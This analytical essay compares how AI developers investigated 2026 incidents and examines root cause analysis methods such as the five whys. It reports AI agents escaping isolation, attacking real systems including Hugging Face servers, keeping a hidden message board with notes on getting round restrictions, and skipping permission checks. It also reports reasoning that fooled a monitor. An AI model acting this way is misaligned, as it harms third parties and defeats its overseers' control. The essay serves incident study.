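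The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a follow-up letter whether these three incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth. Anthropic's first review had used an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that is to investigate the incidents. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. It had tried to abandon the exercise eight times but failed, so the lack of a working way to stop was probably another contributing factor. This case raised the delay before detection from three months to about seven. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

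### From a configuration error to a misaligned model

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The company concluded that the models had been misled, because they had been told there was no internet access and, in their written reasoning, repeatedly described the systems they encountered as part of the exercise.

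By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It attributed the models' behaviour to two alignment failures. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

Its best evidence comes from a test of Mythos 5. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of a real system in about 1% of its steps. It could evidently recognise the signs, but it rarely did so during the task.

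The researchers also replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and inserted evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. Stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

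A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum contributed to the bias. Other AI models graded the replays, and Anthropic has more confidence in the differences between conditions than in any single rate.

The replays also cast doubt on a reassuring finding from July. Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism" partly because its newest model, the internal research model, stopped by itself. When the researchers replayed that moment, the same model backed off only about 5% of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck.

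A separate test provides further evidence that the misconfiguration was not the only cause. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model still acted without authorisation against real targets. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a later company document, the institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models. Ten runs led to a total of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

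Anthropic then tried to trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning back to the model's training, and reported finding no single root cause for that reasoning. But it did name a "proximate cause" for the incidents as a whole, the configuration error, which had exposed a second failure in the model's behaviour.

The search turned up several partial explanations. Milder forms of biased reasoning occurred in a few per cent of training episodes, but they did not become more common as training went on, so the training didn't obviously reward them. Many practice tasks use mock websites, where a model is right to conclude that it is in a simulation. This may have made Claude more likely to conclude the same when it was unsure. Flaws in the tasks may also have contributed. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing practice environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month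 in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems.

Another partial explanation is Anthropic's decision to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without a few early "alignment environments". These were tasks designed to teach a model to respect limits, for example by making the task impossible and rewarding the model only for giving up. The company doubted the quality of these environments and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It had also trained a version with them. The released version scored slightly worse than that one on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable.

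Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake "stemming from imperfect information" that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. A later experiment partly supports this. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a copy of Mythos 5 trained with more alignment environments averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. But the copy was trained with a broader set of environments than the few Anthropic had dropped, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the original decision. The staff who chose the more usable model had a test result that looked like noise, and the later experiment had not yet been run, so it would be easy to judge their decision too harshly in hindsight.

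Several factors pass the but-for test. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been isolated from the internet. In July it also thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. A more cautious model might have stopped before doing damage. These factors involve an outside evaluator, the people who wrote the prompt and the people who trained the model, and none of them could have fixed all three.

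The remedies cover all of these areas. Besides the monitoring it had already announced, Anthropic asked outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation, to confirm that each exercise can be solved, and to put the limits in the prompt. It asked them to phrase each limit as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if a misconfiguration makes the claim false.

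Anthropic is expanding its alignment training and has added similar exercises to its pre-release tests. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs, which is lower but still worrying. Anthropic also found that one of its existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

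### A filter that was off for eleven months

Developers pay outside contractors to talk with their models and rate the answers, and they use the ratings in training. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report that from May 2025 to April 2026, the human-feedback platforms it uses for this work had lacked classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the explanation that a flag Anthropic intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Dangerous requests would have gone through without leaving a warning for anyone to review. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

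Anthropic later had one of its models search the saved conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, but most came from the company's own staff or from testers deliberately trying to draw out dangerous answers. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. The gap therefore looks like a near miss, although a later review can't fully replace a log that was never kept.

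Vendor screening, the classifiers and the logs were three layers of defense in Reason's Swiss cheese model, which works best when each layer has its own weaknesses. Here one flag removed two layers at once, and the third was weak.

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February, while the filters were still off. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", meaning a place where harm could arise. It has raised its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, it also concluded that it was now more likely that other gaps of this kind existed without its knowledge.

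The flag, a technical fault, explains why the filters were off, but not why they stayed off for eleven months or why a company-wide risk assessment missed a system with 50,000 outside users. Perhaps the people who ran the platforms assumed that the safeguards team had covered them, while the safeguards team thought of the platforms as internal tools. That would be a typical failure between teams, but it is a guess. The Next Web's account attributes the gap to the flag and the oversight, and doesn't explain what caused either.

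Another incident in the same Risk Report also involved missing records. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. The company's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the extra agents, so staff learned of the problem only from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

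### The causes side by side

The table below lists only the causes and contributing factors that the developer named in each case. A model's behaviour counts as a cause only where it explains the harm, so GPT-4o's flattery doesn't count, because it was the failure itself. An outside firm counts as a team. The entries for the last two cases follow accounts by The Next Web and ai.rud.is. A dash means that the developer named no cause of that type, though there may have been one.

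Eight cases from three companies cannot show how common any type of cause is. The companies chose which incidents to publish and how to describe them, and they had reasons to prefer some explanations to others. The Next Web reports that Anthropic removed one incident from the public version of its August report, although a Claude model that reviewed the draft had judged it among the most informative about alignment. The accounts also differ greatly in depth. The only case with an entry in every column is the one its developer investigated longest. In July, that row would have included no decision about training and no misaligned model.

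| Case | Single decision | Technical fault | Model behaviour | Cross-team failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok prompt, February 2025 | An employee's edit | – | – | – |
| xAI, Grok prompt, May 2025 | An unauthorised edit that got round review | – | – | – |
| xAI, Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | – | An update that revived old instructions | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o, April 2025 | The launch despite testers' doubts | Training changes that combined badly | – | – |
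| Anthropic, declining answers, August–September 2025 | – | Three overlapping bugs | – | – |
| Anthropic, evaluation incidents, 2026 | Leaving out alignment environments | Internet access left open | Biased reasoning and recklessness | A misunderstanding with the outside evaluator |
| Anthropic, feedback platforms, 2025–2026 | – | A flag that disabled both filters and logging | – | – |
| Anthropic, deleted jobs, 2026 | – | Outdated instructions that led agents to skip permission checks | An agent's probable mistake | – |

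## What went wrong between teams before the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach?

Some OpenAI employees noticed that the company's agents were misbehaving weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know what those employees had seen. This communication failure was within OpenAI, whereas Anthropic traced part of its evaluation incidents to a misunderstanding with an outside firm.

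The break-in happened in July 2026 during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 exercises, and the agents were supposed to work on them separately, with no internet access. They got past the network isolation, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. According to OpenAI, only a small number of its staff used that model, so few people could learn how it tended to behave.

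### Who knew what, and when

Most of what outsiders know about the weeks before the breach comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The trouble began in training, before the test. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note in an internal software service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet.

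Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed "instances of disallowed internet access". OpenAI does not identify the team or say what the team did next. Since these agents were in training, the team may have been researchers rather than security staff, but that is a guess.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and linked it to the message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. Agents had gained administrator access to the software service the day before, though it is unclear whether the responders knew this. The agents kept using that access until 4 July, when they overloaded the service and it went down.

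Responders investigated the outage on 5 July and found the administrator-level compromise. This time OpenAI acted quickly. It took the service offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and had a rebuilt version running by 6 July. But the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The rebuild cleared the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, describes this as a side effect.

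Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. The breach of Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July.

By the time of the restart, the May team had seen an agent use the message board and other agents reach the internet. The June responders had connected the message board with ExploitGym, and the July responders had found the compromise. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that anyone knew all of this. Someone who did might have realised that repairing the service would not be enough, because the agents had been looking for ways round their restrictions, and telling each other what they found, since May.

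After the breach, each company still had information the other lacked. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* recounts that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked by an "autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitor picked up unusual activity inside OpenAI, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The following day they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored and warned Hugging Face, which had already found and replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI concluded from that conversation that its agents were probably the attackers.

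Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (2026) gave an earlier and different account of July. Based on a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference, it reported that the company discovered the agents' messages in early July and removed their ability to post, which would mean that OpenAI restarted the tests knowing its agents had been communicating in secret. But Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". The technical report supports his account of what the leaders knew, although it also lists the message board among the responders' findings of 27 June. Restarting the tests would look reckless if the people who approved it had known about the messages, but it was a much more ordinary mistake if they thought they had repaired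 an ordinary compromised server.

### Why did nobody tell the security leaders?

WIRED asked OpenAI why staff who knew about the message board apparently hadn't alerted Stuckey and the other executives responsible for security. A spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier, and said that its continuing work would lead to better coordination, but did not answer the question.

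Press accounts can make the gap harder to see by treating the company as one person. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. This is compatible with Stuckey's "we weren't aware", because "OpenAI" and "we" refer to different people and he was talking about the messages.

The May team may not have understood what it was looking at. OpenAI writes that the team saw "an agent" use the message board, not that it saw hundreds of agents conspire. OpenAI also found that agents often wrote notes as a kind of external memory, and that other agents later came across them. The Decoder relays a Reuters report that, before the breach, an agent had left notes apparently meant for future versions of itself, with instructions for getting round internal restrictions. Staff who took a message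 for a private note would have had less reason to raise an alarm. The term "message board" may even have come from investigators who already knew about the breach. Stuckey wrote that the investigators' theory at the time was "wildly different" from what the company knows now.

Escapes may also have seemed routine to OpenAI's staff. An employee told TIME, according to The Decoder, that models had broken out of their test environments before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. In a company used to escapes, a team might reasonably fix its own environment and get back to work. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

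All of these explanations are plausible, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of them. They would call for different remedies, such as help from someone who understands agents if a team misread the evidence, or a designated contact if it understood the evidence but didn't know whom to tell.

### A bad call or a missing connection?

The table compares two ways an investigator could explain the events before the breach, either by what particular people decided or by what their colleagues never told them. The entries in the two middle columns are interpretations, and OpenAI has not endorsed any of them in this form.

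| Event | Single-decision reading | Cross-team reading | What OpenAI has not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighting, around 26 May | The team failed to raise an alarm | The team had no clear route to the security leaders | Which team it was, and whether it told anyone |
| Advice, 27 June | On-call staff misjudged the danger | They hadn't heard about May, and it was unclear who could stop the run | What they knew, and who received their advice |
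| Restart, 7 July | Someone approved it too soon | Whoever approved it hadn't heard about the message board | Who approved it, and on what conditions |

The restart passes the but-for test most easily. The breach arose from the evaluations that OpenAI resumed on 7 July, so it would not have happened that week without the restart. But if OpenAI had waited two weeks and resumed with the same safeguards and the same understanding of the problem, the agents would probably have done much the same thing.

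The advice of 27 June is a weaker candidate for a root cause than it first appears. OpenAI took the service offline eight days later, and the agents were back on the internet within three days. A short pause in June might have achieved equally little. It would have helped if someone had used the pause to find out what the agents were doing and for how long, which would have meant talking to the May team.

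It is also uncertain whether the on-call staff decided anything. OpenAI says they "advised", but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says they determined that the evaluation did not need to be stopped, which turns advice into a decision. If the on-call staff could have ended the run and chose not to, the single-decision reading is fair to them, though incomplete. If someone else had the final say, an investigator needs to know whether that person received the advice. The date may also matter, because 27 June was a Saturday and the colleagues who knew what happened in May might not have been at work.

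The cross-team reading combines two claims, one much better supported than the other. The better-supported claim, that information was not passed on, is close to established. OpenAI acknowledges that its leaders did not know about something that other staff had seen twice. In its blog post, it also says that weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs of misalignment" contributed to the incident.

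The claim that authority was unclear is mostly inferred from the remedies. OpenAI's new protocol covers decision rights, which suggests that staff had been unsure who could stop a run, but companies often write down such powers after an accident even if nobody had been in doubt. At least some people could act, since staff took the service offline within a day on 5 July and began stopping the evaluation within hours on 19 July. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company, so stopping a run may also have been technically awkward.

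The strongest argument for the cross-team reading is that OpenAI's experimental model might have been less troublesome if the May sighting had reached people who could pause or repair its training. OpenAI trained the model while agents had the message board and unintended access to the internet. When it later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during training. OpenAI thinks this training probably made it easier for the agents to come up with the idea of a message board during the July test. A brief halt to the test in late June would not have made the model less troublesome.

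### What better communication would not have fixed

Missing information does not excuse everything that happened in July. Security researcher Jake Williams argues in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that OpenAI's security team was negligent because it clearly knew its agents were exploiting the software service, yet did not add enough monitoring to catch them if they tried again.

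The technical report partly supports Williams. OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July included new limits on what agents could request from the service, so the people making them evidently knew where the trouble came from. Even without having heard of a message board, they could have seen that the same agents, given the same exercises, might look for another way out. Williams is judging them in hindsight, and they did rebuild the service and close the route they knew about. The agents came back by a route that nobody at OpenAI had known of, but extra monitoring is useful precisely when defenders don't know which route an attacker will take. On this point, the fault may lie mainly within one team.

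A month after the technical report, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI introduced no additional security protocols in response.

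If this account is right, staff warned OpenAI's top executives, who chose not to act. The emails, as The New York Times describes them, were about monitoring in general, not the message board. They are still relevant to the breach because OpenAI has since acknowledged that it was not running its monitors of models' written reasoning on these evaluations. It believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, since OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitors it used in its investigation, and the deployed version may share those improvements.

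The executives' reply would count as a single decision, or perhaps a series of decisions, and also as what Reason calls a latent condition. Investigators could miss it if they looked only for a communication failure or only at the on-call staff.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The New York Times that the company takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for raising safety issues. OpenAI has not said whether the May team used one of those channels. If the team did, OpenAI would need to explain what happened to the message after the team sent it.

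### What OpenAI counted as a lesson

OpenAI's technical report has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment. In the security chapter, OpenAI warns that attackers may soon use groups of cooperating agents, and recommends several independent layers of defence. In the alignment chapter, it attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": some exercises appeared impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned tasks.

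OpenAI supports this explanation with good evidence. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. But the events that OpenAI says came together all concern the models or the test. An employee saw part of what was happening in May, and others saw more in June. OpenAI does not include what they did with that knowledge among those events.

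The security chapter comes closest to a lesson about teams. In it, OpenAI says that security gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes, or because the person making a change lacks the security background to see why it matters. Either could describe a cross-team failure, but OpenAI is making a general point about live computer systems and does not connect it with anything its staff did before the breach.

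The technical report has no chapter of lessons for incident response, although incident response is one of the four parts of OpenAI's action plan. Readers can infer a problem with escalation from OpenAI's remedies, but OpenAI states the problem more plainly in a blog post published the same day. OpenAI writes in the report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should" have.

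The most important omission is the reasoning of the people involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from OpenAI's employees. The blog post does quote the models. In one passage, an agent recognises that attacking Hugging Face is "arguably unauthorized" and then returns to its goal. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about the on-call staff on 27 June, so outsiders know little about why a human responder thought the run could continue.

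OpenAI may have decent reasons for this. A model's written reasoning is already in the logs, while employees have to be interviewed and may put their careers at risk by talking. Publishing their words could also make other employees less willing to speak up in future. But OpenAI could explain, without naming anyone, what the responders believed, which earlier alerts they could see and whom they called.

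Journalists found other gaps. WIRED noted that OpenAI didn't explain why its alert came a day after the outage began. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that the company left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Forlini also reported that OpenAI asked the outside investigators METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they could not determine what staff knew in May or June.

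A separate review is meant to address those questions. In July an OpenAI spokesperson promised a "thorough review" with external advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The company said it would publish a technical report after the review. When that report came out in August, OpenAI was still examining the practices that had shaped its response before the breach.

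An organisational review may be riskier to publish than a technical one. WIRED reports that attorneys general from 15 states had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the breach, and that Alabama's had subpoenaed the company. Some of the outside experts on the investigation, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were working for OpenAI's lawyers, who may prefer to say little about which employee knew what. OpenAI said the review would inform further improvements to coordination, escalation and response, but it gave no date for publishing the findings and does not appear to have published them by early October 2026.

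## Do single-cause templates miss failures between teams?

Suppose OpenAI's review of the weeks before the Hugging Face breach ended with a form that had space for one root cause. The investigator could write that the on-call staff were wrong to let the evaluation continue on 27 June, or that nobody had told them what their colleagues saw in May. Critics of such forms expect the investigator to choose the on-call staff's decision, which would leave the failure between teams unrecorded.

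An investigator can record a cross-team failure in a one-answer field. In the aspirin case, they can enter the missing joint test as easily as the release manager's approval. The field also does no harm if an incident has only one important cause. But if an incident involves both a mistaken decision and a failure between teams, a one-answer field by definition makes the investigator leave one of them out. The claim that investigators usually leave out the failure between teams needs evidence about what they do in practice.

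Outsiders don't know whether any AI developer's incident template has a field that allows only one answer, but at least one hospital has used one. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied investigations at a large teaching hospital in New York State. The investigating team closed each case by choosing one of four verdicts. If care had fallen below the standard, the team had to attribute this to either "systems" or an "individual practitioner", with no option to choose both.

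### A hundred invented incidents

A hypothetical example shows how such a field affects a company's statistics. An AI developer investigates 100 incidents in a year. In 30 of them, someone made a mistaken decision and every handover worked. In 10, a handover failed although nobody had made a mistaken decision. In 40, the harm required both a mistaken decision and a failed handover. The other 20 were purely technical faults. Mistaken decisions therefore contributed to 70 incidents and failed handovers to 50.

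The table shows what the company would count under different habits of filling in the form.

| How investigators fill in the form | Mistaken decision | Failed handover | Technical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| They record every cause | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| One answer, and they always choose the decision | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| One answer, and they choose the decision in 30 of the 40 mixed cases | 60 | 20 | 20 |
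| One answer, and they split the mixed cases evenly | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| One answer, and they always choose the handover | 30 | 50 | 20 |

The top row adds up to 140 because the mixed cases count twice. Every other row is missing 40 entries, but the form doesn't determine which ones. If investigators always chose the handover, the company would underestimate bad decisions instead. So the arithmetic alone does not show that a one-answer field hides failures between teams. That claim also requires investigators to have some reason to choose the decision over the handover.

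If they do prefer it, the company may choose the wrong safety programme. Suppose it can afford only one next year. Training would prevent 20% of mistaken decisions, and a joint test of changes from different teams would prevent 60% of failed handovers. If the same 100 incidents were to recur, training would prevent 14 of them and joint testing 30. But a manager who sees only the second row expects joint testing to prevent 6, because the form recorded only 10 failed handovers. She therefore chooses training, and the company has 16 more incidents than it would have had with joint testing.

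With these numbers, the manager picks the wrong programme only if investigators name the decision as the cause in more than 30 of the 40 mixed cases. At exactly 30, the two programmes look equally good to her, at 12 incidents each. If investigators split the cases evenly, she still underestimates joint testing but correctly prefers it. A one-answer field can therefore lose a lot of information without changing what a company does. The result also depends on the invented success rates. If training worked as well as joint testing, it would be the better purchase, because decisions contributed to more incidents.

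### Why investigators might prefer the decision

An inquiry has to stop somewhere, and it is tempting to stop at the first act that somebody can correct. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes this temptation in hospitals. Hospitals in many countries investigate serious incidents with root cause analysis, a family of methods for working out how and why an incident happened. Investigating teams may end their analysis at "a cause of mutual convenience" and leave out causes that the organisation feels unable to deal with. Deadlines add to the pressure, and the paper cites limits of 60 days in the UK and 45 in the US.

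A mistaken decision is a convenient cause to name because a manager can speak to the person or reword an instruction, then mark the action as finished within days. Fixing a handover between teams requires two managers to agree on who will do the extra work, and one of them may need more staff.

Peerally and colleagues describe a routine cataract operation in which the patient received the wrong lens. The investigators found that the surgeon had brought one lens into the operating room, an assistant had brought another, which was the wrong one, and the double check had failed. The hospital's action plan included a new protocol stressing the surgeon's individual responsibility for choosing the lens, along with training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient.

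The investigators had noticed a coordination problem and responded mainly by telling one person to be careful. Relying on the surgeon's care was certainly a poor way to prevent a surgeon's mistake. The second error doesn't clearly prove that they chose the wrong remedy, though, because it was different from the first, and a rule about who brings lenses into the room might not have prevented it either.

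An investigation's findings also depend on which team the investigator is from. Suppose an engineer from the memory team investigates the aspirin case. She knows how the summaries work, can read their logs, and soon finds the missing allergy. She may never learn that the dialogue team used to repeat its question. If she does, she may write that the dialogue team removed a safeguard, and so report a failure between two teams as the dialogue team's decision.

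Peerally and colleagues note that local teams usually investigate hospital incidents, whereas other high-risk industries use expert investigators. They also describe a "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to an outcome but no one person is responsible for it or for repairing what caused it. For example, hospital investigators may assign all the responsibility to the hospital, which cannot redesign its equipment, and none to the equipment supplier. Anthropic likewise treated the fixes after its evaluation incidents as its own responsibility.

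Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a past decision by an outcome that the decider could not know. Once an investigator knows about a breach, the earlier advice to let an evaluation run looks like the point where someone could have prevented it. Records also tend to show when a decision was made and who made it, so an investigator who works backwards through a log will find the decision but miss a message that nobody sent, because it left no record.

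But hindsight can also make a failure between teams look worse than it was. In the Hugging Face breach, the sighting in May and the alert in June were each one odd event among many at the time. It seems obvious only afterward that somebody should have connected them, and a company can't have every team tell every other team about every odd event. Investigators who are careful not to blame on-call staff for not predicting the future should be equally careful about blaming "communication".

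### Structural secrecy

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed a deeper reason why organisations miss such connections. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after liftoff in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets argued against launching in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA managers who had heard the argument did not report it to the senior officials who gave final approval.

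Part of Vaughan's explanation was structural secrecy, her term for the way an organisation's ordinary structure can hide information without anyone intending a cover-up. When an organisation divides its work among specialists, each group learns things that the others don't see or couldn't interpret. People summarise information as it moves up the hierarchy, and the doubts drop out. Rules about what to report make this worse, because people who follow them can omit something important without thinking they have done anything wrong. Vaughan argued that the managers who kept quiet about the engineers' objections were largely following the existing rules.

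Structural secrecy, in which divisions between teams keep one from learning what another has seen, can contribute to an accident and then make it harder to explain. The same divisions are still there during the investigation. An investigator who interviews the people named in the incident log learns only what those people knew, even if they answer honestly. The people who knew the rest may not realise that their information is relevant, and nothing in the log would lead the investigator to them.

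Structural secrecy fits the OpenAI case well. It explains how people can miss a warning without anybody hiding it, but it is too general to predict which warning they will miss. The fit also doesn't show that reorganising the company would have prevented the breach, because every large organisation divides its work and most don't have an accident in any given week.

### Asking why five times

The best-known method for getting past the first convenient answer is the five whys, which comes from the car maker Toyota. The investigator states the problem, asks why it happened, asks why that was so, and carries on until she has asked about five times. An engineer might apply it to the aspirin case like this:

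1. Why did the assistant suggest aspirin? It had no record of the allergy.
2. Why? The summary had left it out.
3. Why? The memory team tested whether summaries kept the main points, and not whether they kept medical details.
4. Why? The team had no list of details that every summary must keep.
5. Why? The company had never written one.

The engineer's analysis is decent, since it blames no one and its last answer concerns the company, but it never mentions the dialogue team. Had she started with "Why did the assistant not ask about allergies again?", she would have ended at the dialogue team's short test conversations and never reached the summaries. Starting with "Why did no test catch this?" would have led her to the missing joint test in a step or two. The five whys can uncover a failure between teams, but only if the first answer happens to lead to one.

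Alan Card argues that investigators of harm to patients should abandon the method. He considers a patient who receives another patient's medicine. One chain of whys runs from an unchecked wristband to a missing wristband, a broken printer, a jammed label and finally the printer's poor design. An equally reasonable chain starts with two patients with similar names in the same room, continues to a shortage of nurses during a norovirus outbreak, and ends at a culture of just getting the job done. Two teams could therefore follow the method correctly and recommend completely different fixes.

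Card diagrammed this one error and counted more than 75 causes and contributing factors along 30 paths. An investigator using the five whys would select one of them to fix, or perhaps two, which is less than 3%. Card also objects to the assumption that the last answer is the best place to act. If nurses physically could not give a medicine without scanning the patient's wristband, the hospital could worry less about its printers.

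The 3% figure makes the method look somewhat worse than it is, because every item in the diagram counts equally. No hospital could fix 75 things after one mistake, so someone has to choose among them whichever method is used. A single chain also need not end with an individual, since one of Card's own ends in the organisation's culture. His stronger objection is that the method gives investigators no way to notice the paths they didn't take. This is a particular problem for failures between teams, which often occur where two paths meet.

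The National Health Service (NHS) in England has become warier of the five whys. NHS Improvement's *Root cause analysis* (2018) told staff that they could use the method on its own and that it would help them deal with the "true cause" of a problem. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) called the result "a very superficial review" and ruled the method out as a key technique for investigating incidents that arise from complex systems.

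### Manuals shape what investigators find

The five whys is a single tool, but professional investigators usually work from a longer manual. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight such manuals to see what each assumed about how accidents happen. They concluded that the causes found in an investigation reflect the assumptions of its manual. They added the principle "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix", because the causes in a report typically become the list of things to repair.

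All eight manuals used what the authors call complex linear models. These models allow for many causes, including weak defences and old management decisions, but still trace them along lines that lead to the accident. Reason's Swiss cheese model is a familiar example of this general kind. Such models work well when something broke or somebody made a mistake, and less well when parts of the system did not work together.

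In general, the manuals covered people, technology, organisation and information, so investigators who followed them would have had somewhere to record a failed handover. This counts against the simplest version of the complaint about templates, that investigators miss failures between teams because the form has no category for them. However, the study analysed manuals and did not give the same accident to several investigators with different manuals, so it could not measure how much a manual changes the findings.

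A remedy also doesn't follow automatically from a cause. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues (2010) examine the factors other than causes that influence which remedies investigators recommend. They argue that these factors go beyond the cognitive and political biases that safety researchers usually discuss. If they are right, a company could improve its list of causes and still make the same repairs as before.

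### What happened in hospitals

The best evidence on this question comes from hospitals, because they have written thousands of investigation reports and researchers have been able to read many of them. These researchers often grade remedies by strength. A weak remedy, such as training or a reminder, works only if people change their behavior. A strong one changes the equipment or the surroundings so that the error becomes difficult or impossible.

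Kellogg and colleagues reviewed all 302 root cause analyses that their hospital carried out from 2001 to 2008, 106 of which included proposed remedies. Their detailed results list 499 remedies. (The abstract gives 731, but its percentages match the lower figure.) Training accounted for 20% of the remedies, process changes for 19.6% and reinforcement of an existing policy for 15.2%. Institutional changes made up 1.8%.

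In one case, a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators wrote that the hospital's counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence", named human error as a factor, and proposed reminding staff of the policy. Surgical teams left objects inside patients 25 times during the study, and the hospital investigated each time. The authors believe these errors recurred because the remedies were weak, although they acknowledge that no hospital can eliminate every type of error.

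These investigators came from more than one team. A typical group had six to eight members, including senior doctors and nurses from every discipline involved, and a member of the hospital's quality office led it. If narrow membership were the only cause of weak remedies, this hospital should have done better. The investigators did sometimes notice failures between departments. After another lost sponge, they found that an X-ray had not covered the whole abdomen, and recommended that the surgeon and the radiologist agree on the area in future. Kellogg and colleagues counted such remedies as process changes, so their table doesn't show how many there were.

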